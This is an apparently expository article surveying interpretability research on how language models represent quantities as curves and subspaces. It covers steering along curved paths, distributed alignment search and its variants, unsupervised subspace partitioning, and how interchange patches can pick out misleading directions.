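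Two interventions confirm that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Zeroing it in an early layer had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline. This is much more selective than deleting Wang's copying plane, which also damaged ordinary prediction. In the aluminum prompt, the researchers then subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, only within the six dimensions. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

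### How heads compare two curves

The newline token at the end of each line represents that line's width on a separate curve. Attention heads called boundary heads compare the current count, in their queries, with this width, in their keys.

A simplified example shows why curves help. Suppose a count of i characters lies at 2i degrees on a circle, and a line width of k characters lies at 2k degrees. If the head's QK matrix rotates the count by 10 degrees, the attention score is the cosine of 2(i + 5 − k) degrees. The score peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width. If both numbers lay along straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the score would keep rising as the count grew.

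Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of twist in Haiku. In the residual stream, the probe vectors for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine never exceeds about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key weights transform the vectors, the cosine reaches nearly 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

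The figure near 1 needs some caution, because the lengths of queries and keys depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside a head. The heads' actual attention is better evidence. Each boundary head attends to the newline most strongly at a particular distance from the end of the line, and that distance differs between heads.

The first boundary head responds similarly with 5 and 17 characters remaining, so its output alone isn't enough for later components to distinguish these cases. The model typically uses about three such heads in a layer. Each head's output varies almost along a single line, but their sum traces a curve in a plane that spaces the values evenly. Ablating this plane again mainly affected newlines, and changing the number of remaining characters encoded in the plane changed the prediction in the aluminum prompt.

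Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single linear boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a newline position above an ordinary one 91 percent of the time.

### How several heads write one curve

Attention heads also combine their outputs to produce the character count. In layer 0, each of the important heads writes almost along a single line, but their combined output forms a curve. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

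The heads use the previous newline as a starting point. Head 1 in layer 0 attends to it for roughly the first four tokens of a line and writes towards counts of 5 to 20. After that, the head spreads its attention over recent tokens and writes towards about 40, with a correction if those tokens are unusually short or long. Other heads switch at different points, so the heads' combined output distinguishes counts that no single head could. Heads in layer 1 do something similar, but they can also refine layer 0's estimate.

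If this explanation is right, the model should make mistakes when its counting heads are distracted from the previous newline. The researchers noticed that in records of code changes, some of these heads attend to the string "@@" instead. They inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model's newline prediction was disrupted. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had a moderate effect on the prediction, and the strings that distracted the heads more tended to disrupt it more.

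Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens. Their account may also not carry over fully to other models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing three directions fitted to a helix of character counts had little effect within the original range of line widths, though errors grew for wider lines. However, an ideal helix fitted the base model poorly over counts from 20 to 300 (R² = 0.18), so those three directions may have missed much of the real curve.

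### Why a curve bends through extra dimensions

Two dimensions don't allow a sharp comparison, but extra dimensions improve the resolution. In the circle example, the head that should respond when five characters remain still has a score of cos 30° = 0.87 when 20 remain. Suppose the counts and widths also go round a second circle, in two further dimensions, four times as fast. The score on that circle is cos 120° = −0.5 when 20 characters remain, so averaging the two circles lowers the score there to (0.87 − 0.5)/2 = 0.18, while the score at five stays at 1.

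As a side effect, they also make the average score rise again to 0.5 when 50 characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found such rebounds in Haiku and call them ringing. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, vectors for counts further apart have negative cosines with each other, and vectors for counts further apart still have positive ones. The researchers started from an ideal pattern in which each count's vector resembled only those of its neighbours and was perpendicular to the rest. Compressing this pattern as accurately as possible into five dimensions produced the same ringing.

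The curve is a compromise between keeping counts distinguishable and using few dimensions. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A single line through the origin would use one, but the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1 to keep neighbouring counts equally far apart. Normalisation would then remove most of that difference in length. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still be easy to tell apart.

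*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a related explanation, based on what a linear reader can compute. (A manifold is the general term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents.) Suppose a quantity z runs from 0 to 1. If a model stores z along only one direction, no linear reader can respond most strongly to values in the middle. If the model also stores z² along a second direction, a reader can compute 4z − 4z², which is 0 at both ends and 1 at z = ½. The points (z, z²) form a curve. Each further power of z lets linear readers compute more functions and bends the curve into another dimension.

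They also work out what distance along such a curve means. They assume that each value of the feature corresponds to one point on the curve, without jumps, and that for nearby values a distance d apart, the cosine similarity is some function g(d²). For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2g(d²), or about −2g′(0)d² when d is small. Adding up many short steps gives

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × distance between the values

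So distances along the curve should match distances between the values, up to a constant factor, even where straight-line distances don't.

In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order. Distances along the curve match differences in log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99, rather than differences in the years themselves. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are nearly five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. Modell and colleagues chose 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year, but they tried the logarithm only after the ordinary scale didn't fit, so the result needs checking in other models. They also found that the weekday and month circles in Mistral bend into a third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

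The theory describes what a model could gain from a curve, but it doesn't show how training produces one. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that trace the arrangement of the days of the week to statistics of the training text.

### One curve or many sparse directions

Gurnee and colleagues had first described the character count with ten sparse features, each active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions. The researchers regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object.

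The features were easier to find. An earlier attempt with probes and patching failed, partly because the researchers were looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. But the features make the mechanism look more complicated than it is. Described in terms of features, a boundary head's twist becomes a table of separate interactions between every count feature and every width feature, which doesn't explain why one shift works for all widths.

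If the curve is fundamental, features for distant counts, such as 20 and 100, should not be strongly active together, and the number of features depends on the autoencoder, since a larger one could divide the curve more finely. If the features are the model's own units, autoencoders of different sizes should find the same ones.

The evidence is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges with dictionaries of three sizes, as expected if the features are separate units, although they suggest that the fixed starting point at zero keeps the division stable. They also found some features that cover the same counts but respond to different line widths. Modell and colleagues conjecture that sparse autoencoders generally learn directions that trace a curve, and that this explains much of feature splitting. For the character count, the curve is the simpler description of how the heads work,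 but researchers can draw such a curve only when they know the underlying variable, and they know it for few features.

### When straight steering goes wrong

A steering vector moves activations in a straight line, which can take them off a curve. On the weekday circle, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 of the radius from the centre, so its day signal is weak.

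Wurgaft and colleagues tested the consequences in Llama 3.1 8B, with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the different answers, and replaced the model's activation with points along the curve or along a straight line between the same endpoints. Probability moved from each answer to the next along the curve, but jumped between answers that weren't neighbours along the line. Near the line's midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer. When the researchers searched for activations that made the output change naturally, the path they found bent like the fitted curve.

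They also report that distances along the activation curve correlate almost perfectly with distances along a similar curve of output probabilities. For ages the correlation is 0.999, against 0.36 for straight-line distances between activations. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because both curves pass through the same values in the same order, so distances along them tend to increase together. The interventions are stronger evidence, but only about the points between the start and end of a path. The curved and straight paths end at the same activation, so both work equally well for changing Monday directly to Thursday.

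*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model whose predictions followed a bell curve. Steering the activations in a straight line to move the mean from 300 towards 700 made the distribution much too wide when the mean reached 500. Steering along the curve formed by the activations moved the mean while roughly preserving the width.

It's less clear whether curvature explains steering failures for behaviours such as power-seeking, where nobody knows in advance what the curve should look like. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a method that follows curved paths steered two small models better than a linear one. In artificial data, its advantage grew with the curvature. To show that real activations are curved, they trained autoencoders to compress them, then divided the length of the shortest path between two compressed points, measured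 through the decoder, by the straight-line distance between those points. This ratio can differ from 1 even in a flat space, because the decoder stretches distances. The steering results are therefore more convincing evidence of curvature than the ratio, though a more flexible method could also do better for other reasons.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared how well steering worked in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. Braun suggests that the unreliable behaviours have nonlinear representations. But the differences would also point in different directions if a set of questions involved several behaviours, each with its own linear representation.

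## Finding a subspace by exchanging its contents between inputs

In the experiments on weekdays and line widths, researchers first found a subspace by studying activations, then tested it by writing new values into it. Researchers can also search directly for a subspace where exchanging the contents between inputs has a particular effect. They must state that effect in advance, usually by proposing an algorithm that the network might follow.

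### When an algorithm is a faithful simplification

A network may give the same answers as a short algorithm but reach them in a different way. Causal abstraction is a theory that sets a stricter standard than matching answers. It pairs each intermediate variable of the algorithm with a part of the network. The algorithm is a faithful simplification only if setting a variable to some value has the same effect on the answer as setting the matching part of the network to the corresponding value. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write this condition as

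τ(N[I ← i](x)) = H[τ(I ← i)](τ(x))

Here N is the network, H is the algorithm, x is an input, and I ← i means setting part I of the network to i. The function τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation has to hold for every input and every such change.

Researchers don't know in advance which activation corresponds to a given value of a variable, so they use patching. They run the model on a source input for which the variable has the desired value, then copy the matching part of the activations into a run on a base input. They make the same exchange in the algorithm and compare its answer with the model's.

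### The subspace patch and its score

Suppose the matching part is a subspace. If h_b and h_s are the activations at the same place in the base and source runs, and P is the projection onto the subspace, the patched activation is

h = h_b − P h_b + P h_s

The patch replaces the base run's component in the subspace with the source run's and leaves the rest unchanged. The model then continues from h. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the patched network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

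Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer has two units. The first input writes along (0.94, 0.34) and the second along (−0.34, 0.94), and the network answers "true" if the values of the two units add up to more than 1.8. The input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the sum for any other input is at most 1.28, so the network is always right.

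The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and checks that both are 1. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), exchanging the first variable makes the algorithm output "true". If we assume that the first hidden unit holds this variable, we copy the source's value of 0.60 into the base activation, (−0.34, 0.94). The result, (0.60, 0.94), adds up to only 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If we instead patch along the direction (0.94, 0.34), we replace the base's component of 0 with the source's component of 1. The result is (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true".

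The patch along (0.94, 0.34) matches the algorithm on all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, for an IIA of 1. Swapping the first unit fails only on the pair above, so its IIA is still 15/16, or 0.94. A network that always output "false" would score 0.75, so a high IIA means little without a baseline.

The formula also works only if the variable's subspace is perpendicular to everything that should stay fixed. In an earlier example, two features had the write directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If both have strength 1 in the base, the stream holds (1.6, 0.8), and if they have strengths 1 and 3 in the source, it holds (2.8, 2.4). Patching along (1, 0) gives (2.8, 0.8), which changes the first feature's strength to 2.2, although it was 1 in both inputs. No other line works, because a line that exchanged only the first feature would have to be both parallel to (1, 0) and perpendicular to (0.6,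 0.8), which is impossible.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues' method for finding the subspace is called distributed alignment search (DAS). The investigator first chooses an algorithm, a site in the network (such as one layer's activation at one token), and the number of dimensions k for each variable. DAS then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a base input and a source input, and run the algorithm on the base with the variable's value from the source. Its answer becomes the target.
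2. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each activation at the site by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source, then rotate back.
4. Finish the base run, measure how far the network's output is from the target, and adjust R by gradient descent.

The network's weights stay frozen. Changing R changes only which subspace the patch exchanges, so the search looks for an existing subspace and doesn't teach the network the task. Rotating the first k coordinates among themselves doesn't change the patch, so DAS identifies a subspace but not particular directions within it. The investigator assigns a second variable to another block of coordinates and can fill that block from a second source input.

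Many recent studies use the simplest version, with k = 1. For example, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) learns one direction for each layer and token position from pairs of minimally different sentences. Learning a single vector instead of a whole rotation makes it practical to search many sites.

### Hierarchical equality

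Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task from psychology. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if w = x and y = z, or if w ≠ x and y ≠ z. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. They represented each object by a random vector and trained a small network with three hidden layers to solve the task perfectly.

The natural algorithm first computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the results. An alternative stores the identity of w and does everything else at the end. Both algorithms always give the right answer, so we can only find out which one the network follows by intervening on it. The table shows the IIA in each layer. The DAS results are for 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable.

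| Variables and search method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Both equalities, search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Both equalities, neurons closest to the DAS result | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Identity of w, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

In layer 1, exchanging a rotated subspace has exactly the effect of exchanging an equality, while exchanging a group of neurons often doesn't. Distributed alignment search (DAS) still scored 0.97 with two dimensions per variable and 0.88 with one. By layer 2, the equalities can no longer be exchanged separately, perhaps because the network has already combined them into an answer.

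These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used for training. The neuron search tried only windows of adjacent neurons, so it missed the scattered set that scored 0.73, and there could be better sets that neither method found. But a set would have to be much better than these to match DAS.

A perfect IIA does not establish what the subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues therefore learned a second rotation inside the subspace for "w = x" to look for a part that held only the identity of w. The IIA was 0.51, about chance, so the network seems to store the equality itself.

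They got a different result for BERT, which they had trained to classify whether one sentence implies another. In layer 9, a subspace of 256 dimensions had a perfect IIA for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But half of that subspace carried the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 0.98. BERT seems to store the two words there and compute their relation later. The first test couldn't distinguish this from storing the relation itself, because exchanging both words also exchanges their relation.

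### Learning the number of dimensions

DAS requires a new search for every value of k, and a stream vector in a large model has thousands of dimensions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced a version called Boundless DAS that learns k along with the rotation. It replaces the sharp cut-off after coordinate k with a gradual one. Near the upper boundary b of a variable's block, coordinate i of the patched activation takes a share

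m_i = 1/(1 + e^(−(b − i)/β))

from the source and 1 − m_i from the base. If b is 200 and β is 5, coordinate 195 takes 73 percent of its value from the source and coordinate 205 takes 27 percent. Moving b slightly changes the output slightly, so gradient descent can adjust it. During training, β shrinks towards zero, which makes the cut-off sharp again. With β = 0.5, the same two coordinates take more than 99.9 percent and less than 0.1 percent from the source.

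Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chat model based on LLaMA. They gave it a price and asked it to say yes only if the price lay between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. They compared four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly. The table gives the highest IIA over all the layers and tokens they tried, and the approximate IIA with a random rotation.

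| What the exchanged variables represent | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The algorithms that check the limits separately are much better supported, scoring 0.36 to 0.40 above the random baseline, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for the others. The IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because a patch sometimes corrects a mistake. The variables appeared around layer 10 at tokens shortly after the price, and in later layers at the last token.

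The subspaces also worked in new conditions. A rotation that Wu and colleagues trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 reached an IIA of 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the question lowered the IIA only from 0.86 to 0.83. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No" also gave an IIA of 0.83, but the swap worked less well at the final token in the last few layers, where the subspaces probably hold the answer word rather than the result of a comparison.

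In successful runs, each variable occupied 5 to 10 percent of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096 dimensions. A yes-or-no variable could fit in one dimension, so the learned size is better treated as sufficient than as the number of dimensions the model needs.

The low scores for the other algorithms are weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss a variable the model represents nonlinearly. They also could only test algorithms they had thought of. IIA compares only answers, so it can't distinguish two algorithms that give the same answers under the exchanges tested. For example, the result for the lower limit doesn't show how Alpaca compares the two numbers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies a related task in more detail, using DAS to locate the difference between two numbers and the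 difference between their units as separate variables.

### Other ways to choose the subspace

Researchers can patch any subspace, however they chose it. To choose one, they use supervised searches such as DAS, averages or probes, or methods that divide the whole space without labels.

| Method | Main assumption | Data | Choice of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | The feature shifts activations by about the same vector on every input | Texts with and without the feature | Always 1 |
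| Linear probe | The directions that predict the feature are also suitable for changing it | Activations labelled with the feature's value | Number of probe outputs, or a cut-off on their singular values |
| Supervised search | The variable is the right one and lies in a linear subspace | Pairs of inputs, with the correct answer after each exchange | Trial and error, or learned |
| Unsupervised partition | Different variables lie in perpendicular subspaces that share little information | Unlabelled activations | Merging subspaces until the rest share little information |

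Averages and probes take little compute, but they only show where information is present. A patch can then provide new evidence that the model uses that information. DAS optimises the patch directly, so success on its training pairs is weaker evidence, and a patch can succeed even in a subspace that the model doesn't normally use. An unsupervised method doesn't optimise for any particular behaviour, which makes a successful patch more convincing, but it may return subspaces that don't match any variable a person would recognise.

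### Dividing the whole space without labels

The most developed unsupervised method so far is neighbor distance minimization, from *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025). It builds on the observation that many features exclude one another. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "cat". Such features can share dimensions without interfering, while features that often occur together are better stored in separate dimensions. Huang and Hahn tested this in the toy model of superposition, with two groups of 20 features and at most one active feature per group. The model stored the groups in perpendicular subspaces and used superposition only within each.

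Suppose a three-dimensional space has two groups of features, three in the horizontal plane and two along the vertical axis. Each activation is the sum of at most one feature from each group. If we project many activations onto the horizontal plane, they fall on three lines, so most points have a close neighbour. If we project them onto a vertical plane instead, the points mix the two groups and spread over an area, with larger gaps between neighbours.

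The method therefore learns a rotation that makes each activation's nearest neighbour within each subspace as close as possible. This also makes the subspaces more independent. Nearest-neighbour distances provide an estimate of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and

total correlation = Σ H(h_s) − H(h)

where H(h_s) is the entropy of the activations in subspace s and H(h) is that of the whole activation. Total correlation is zero only if the subspaces are independent. Because a rotation doesn't change H(h), lowering the entropy within the subspaces lowers their total correlation.

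Merging determines how many dimensions each subspace has. For GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn began with 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions each. During training, they regularly estimated the mutual information between each pair of subspaces and divided it by the pair's total number of dimensions. They merged pairs for which this ratio exceeded a threshold, and stopped when no pair did. Each of the four layers they tested ended up with 11 to 13 subspaces.

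They evaluated the method on known circuits in GPT-2 small. Four tests changed a name or its position in the indirect-object task. The fifth used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with its contents from the same sentence with 01 in place of 32. In layer 9, replacing the contents of one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid year by 30 percentage points, while doing so for any other subspace lowered it by at most 5.

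To measure how concentrated these effects were, they used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all of it. They also calculated it after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension or variance, since a large subspace could otherwise win just by containing everything. The averages over all five tests and the three versions of the coefficient were:

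| How the subspaces were chosen | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, largest variance in the smallest subspaces | 0.38 |
| Principal components, largest variance in the largest subspaces | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn chose the training settings using the same five tests, which favours their method. But 22 of the 24 settings they tried scored above 0.56, so this selection can't explain the whole advantage. The clustered features did better than their method on two of the tests before any correction for dimension or variance.

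The subspaces depend on the text as well as the model. When Huang and Hahn collected activations from text similar to GPT-2's training data, instead of a more diverse collection, the best average fell to 0.61. A high Gini coefficient doesn't show that a subspace carries only one variable, though their inspection of similar activations suggests that some subspaces have a consistent meaning, such as the current token, the previous token or the topic.

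They also tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When asked about his prize, the model could copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". Before patching, it copied about 60 percent of the time on questions of this kind. Replacing the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a text about an invented person made the model copy every time. Patching the same subspace from a text that broke only the link to the false statement had no effect, but patching another subspace, of 64 dimensions, from that text did. Recall and copying therefore seem to depend on partly separate subspaces. Without a known circuit for the task, we can't tell exactly what information those subspaces carry.

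Starting from 32 dimensions also limits what the method can find. A variable with few values, such as whether a text is positive or negative, might need only one or two dimensions, so several such variables could end up in the same subspace.

### A subspace for tasks learned from examples

A language model can often infer a task from examples in its prompt. For example, after several pairs of countries and capitals, it gives the capital of the next country. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the residual stream that carries information about the task in Llama-3-8B. They used 34 relations, such as country to capital, with 12 examples per prompt.

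They chose the subspace in a similar way to a linear probe. At the last token of the prompt in layer 30, near the end of the model, they recorded the activations H and matched them with Y, the unembedding vectors of the correct answers. They then computed

C = HᵀY/n

where n is the number of prompts, and kept the leading directions on the activation side until these accounted for 98 percent of the sum of C's squared singular values. This took 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. The number was fairly stable, at 68 to 74 for prompts with 2 to 12 examples. It fell to about 61 when Tang and colleagues used more data to estimate the subspace.

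They then patched activations from prompts with good examples into runs on the same questions without usable examples.

| Part patched | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| Subspace of 73 dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |

With good examples and no patch, accuracy was 66.0 percent. In another experiment, activations were patched in from a prompt about a different relation, and the model's answer followed it 58.8 percent of the time with the learned subspace, but only 2.3 percent with a random subspace of the same size and 3.3 percent with one from an unrelated task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 45-dimensional subspace recovered 83.7 percent of the gap.

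These results show that a small part of the late residual stream is enough to produce most of the benefit of the examples. It's less clear that this part represents the task. Tang and colleagues chose directions only two layers before the end, based on their relation to the correct answers' unembedding vectors, so the subspace may mainly hold the answer the model has already computed. Both patching experiments kept the question's subject the same, so transferring the answer would give the same result as transferring the task.

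Patching between prompts with different subjects could distinguish these explanations. Suppose the source prompt asks for the capital of France and the base prompt asks for the language of Japan. The patched model should answer "Tokyo" if the subspace carries the task and "Paris" if it carries the answer.

The 0 percent in the table depends on the experiment, and the dimensions outside the subspace are sometimes useful. Tang and colleagues added the changes caused by the examples to runs without any examples. The changes outside the subspace gave 39 percent accuracy with one example and 58 percent with 12. The subspace alone reached about 66 percent, and the full model reached 75 percent.

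The 98 percent cut-off is also a convention. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies a similar subspace, instead chooses k by comparing the real data with shuffled data. It finds that larger subspaces have stronger effects when patched, but share less of their structure across contexts. A stronger effect alone is a poor reason to prefer a larger k, since patching all the dimensions replaces the whole activation.

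### Comparisons on shared tasks

Researchers have recently begun to compare these methods on common tasks, mainly those in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). In one task, the method must find the subspace that holds the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. In another, based on the RAVEL dataset, it must find separate subspaces for a city's country, continent and language.

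DAS has generally been the strongest existing method, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that it was the best baseline on these tasks. Unsupervised methods are narrowing the gap on some tasks. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of local variation. On the multiple-choice task, it scores up to 15 points higher than sparse autoencoders. It finds the regions without supervision, but still uses labelled pairs to select which centres and directions belong to a variable.

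The RAVEL task would be a poor test of Huang and Hahn's method. As they point out, a city's country and continent share a lot of information, so the method might merge the subspaces that the task is supposed to separate. A low score wouldn't necessarily mean that the method had found subspaces that don't match the model's organisation.

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) try to reduce what a supervised search requires. They note that DAS uses the proposed algorithm only for the answers it gives, so investigators shouldn't have to write the whole algorithm. Their method instead needs a list of possible answers for each prompt and a rule for how an exchange should change the choice among them.

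For example, a base question might label its options X, C, P and A, with the second one correct, while a source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, with the fourth one correct. Exchanging the position of the correct option should change the answer to the base question from C to A. The method trains the subspace so that the patched model gives X, C, P and A the same probabilities that the original model gives K, B, Q and D, respectively, on the source question. This doesn't require the correct answers, and the training can use questions that the model gets wrong.

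On MIB, this method performed about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. It still depends on choosing a sensible variable, and Muratore and Mathis also choose the subspace's size in advance. The list of answers isn't always easy to write. To find the subspace for carrying a digit in addition, for example, the investigator has to list the sums with and without the carry, which requires solving the problem.

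In the BlackboxNLP shared task, a version of DAS with a nonlinear network in place of the rotation scored even higher than DAS. The organisers caution that this version needs more validation, because an unrestricted alignment map can make any network appear to follow any algorithm.

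## How a successful intervention can pick out the wrong subspace

Even when a search considers only rotations, a successful patch does not prove that the model normally uses the patched subspace. A patch along one direction can change the model's answer exactly as the proposed algorithm predicts, even if the part of the model containing that direction normally contributes nothing to the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen and gives examples from GPT-2.

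### Two directions that work only together

A patch along a direction can change the output only if the activations on the two inputs differ along that direction and later components respond to changes along it. If the activations don't differ, the patch replaces a value with itself. A direction can have both properties without carrying the feature, because the two properties can come from two unrelated directions.

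Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if no change along it can affect the output, for example because the next weights ignore it. They call a direction dormant if exchanging its values between ordinary inputs has almost no effect, although some other value would change the output. Suppose a disconnected direction d varies with the feature, while a dormant direction m, perpendicular to d, stays constant. Patching along either one alone does nothing. But suppose we patch along (d + m)/√2, and the two activations differ by Δ along d. The patch then adds

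(Δ/2) d + (Δ/2) m

The first term has no effect. The second moves the activation along the dormant direction to a value it never normally takes, which changes the output. An equal mixture of d and m is the most effective, because intervening along a direction at an angle α to d adds Δ cos α sin α along m, which is largest at 45 degrees.

Their smallest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output. The input weights are (1, 0, 1), so the hidden activation is (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 0 + x = x. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 is always zero, but changing it would strongly affect the output. Unit 3 carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

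| Patched part | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the right output for any pair of inputs. It adds half the difference between the inputs to unit 2, and the output weight of 2 doubles that amount. An interchange test would give this direction a perfect score, the same as unit 3. But the patch can create activations that no input produces, such as (3, 2, 1), and exchanging the whole plane that contains the direction has no effect.

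### The same test in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in a real model, using the indirect-object circuit. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the name position to avoid, and the name movers, which read that signal. The original study of the circuit found no significant contribution from this MLP.

They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this MLP's 3,072 hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. Each was supposed to hold the position of the names. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, and measured how much of the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names disappeared. At 100 percent, the patch closes the gap on average, and above 100 percent, it reverses the gap.

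The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the MLP's output. As a check, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in these dimensions and patched along the rest. Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component, so there they instead removed the part that the query weights of three name movers map to zero. The dimensions removed were three-quarters of the space in both cases.

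| Patched part | Gap removed | Gap removed without the ignored part | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | – | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | – | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |
| Direction that most affects the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 106.5% | 45.1% |

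The last column gives the result of the full patch, before the check. Patching the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half the gap. Most of that effect depended on variation that the output weights ignore. The ignored part of the direction had length 0.65 and the rest had length 0.75, close to the equal mixture the theory predicts.

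The residual-stream direction lost little of its effect under the check. Makelov and colleagues had also calculated, without using the model's answers, the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.78. The S-inhibition heads were the only attention heads that wrote different amounts along the residual-stream direction for the two name orders.

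Overfitting can't explain the result in the MLP, because Makelov and colleagues tested each direction on names, objects, places and sentence templates that the search had not used. The problem persisted when they allowed more dimensions. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP removed 62 percent of the gap, but patching its ignored and remaining parts as separate directions removed only 17 percent. In the residual stream, the corresponding figures were 190 and 200 percent.

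The most convincing evidence comes from an MLP with random weights. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in its hidden activations, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the gap than patching along the direction in the trained MLP did. A random MLP can't have learned to process name positions, so a successful patch there shows only where the layer is in the network.

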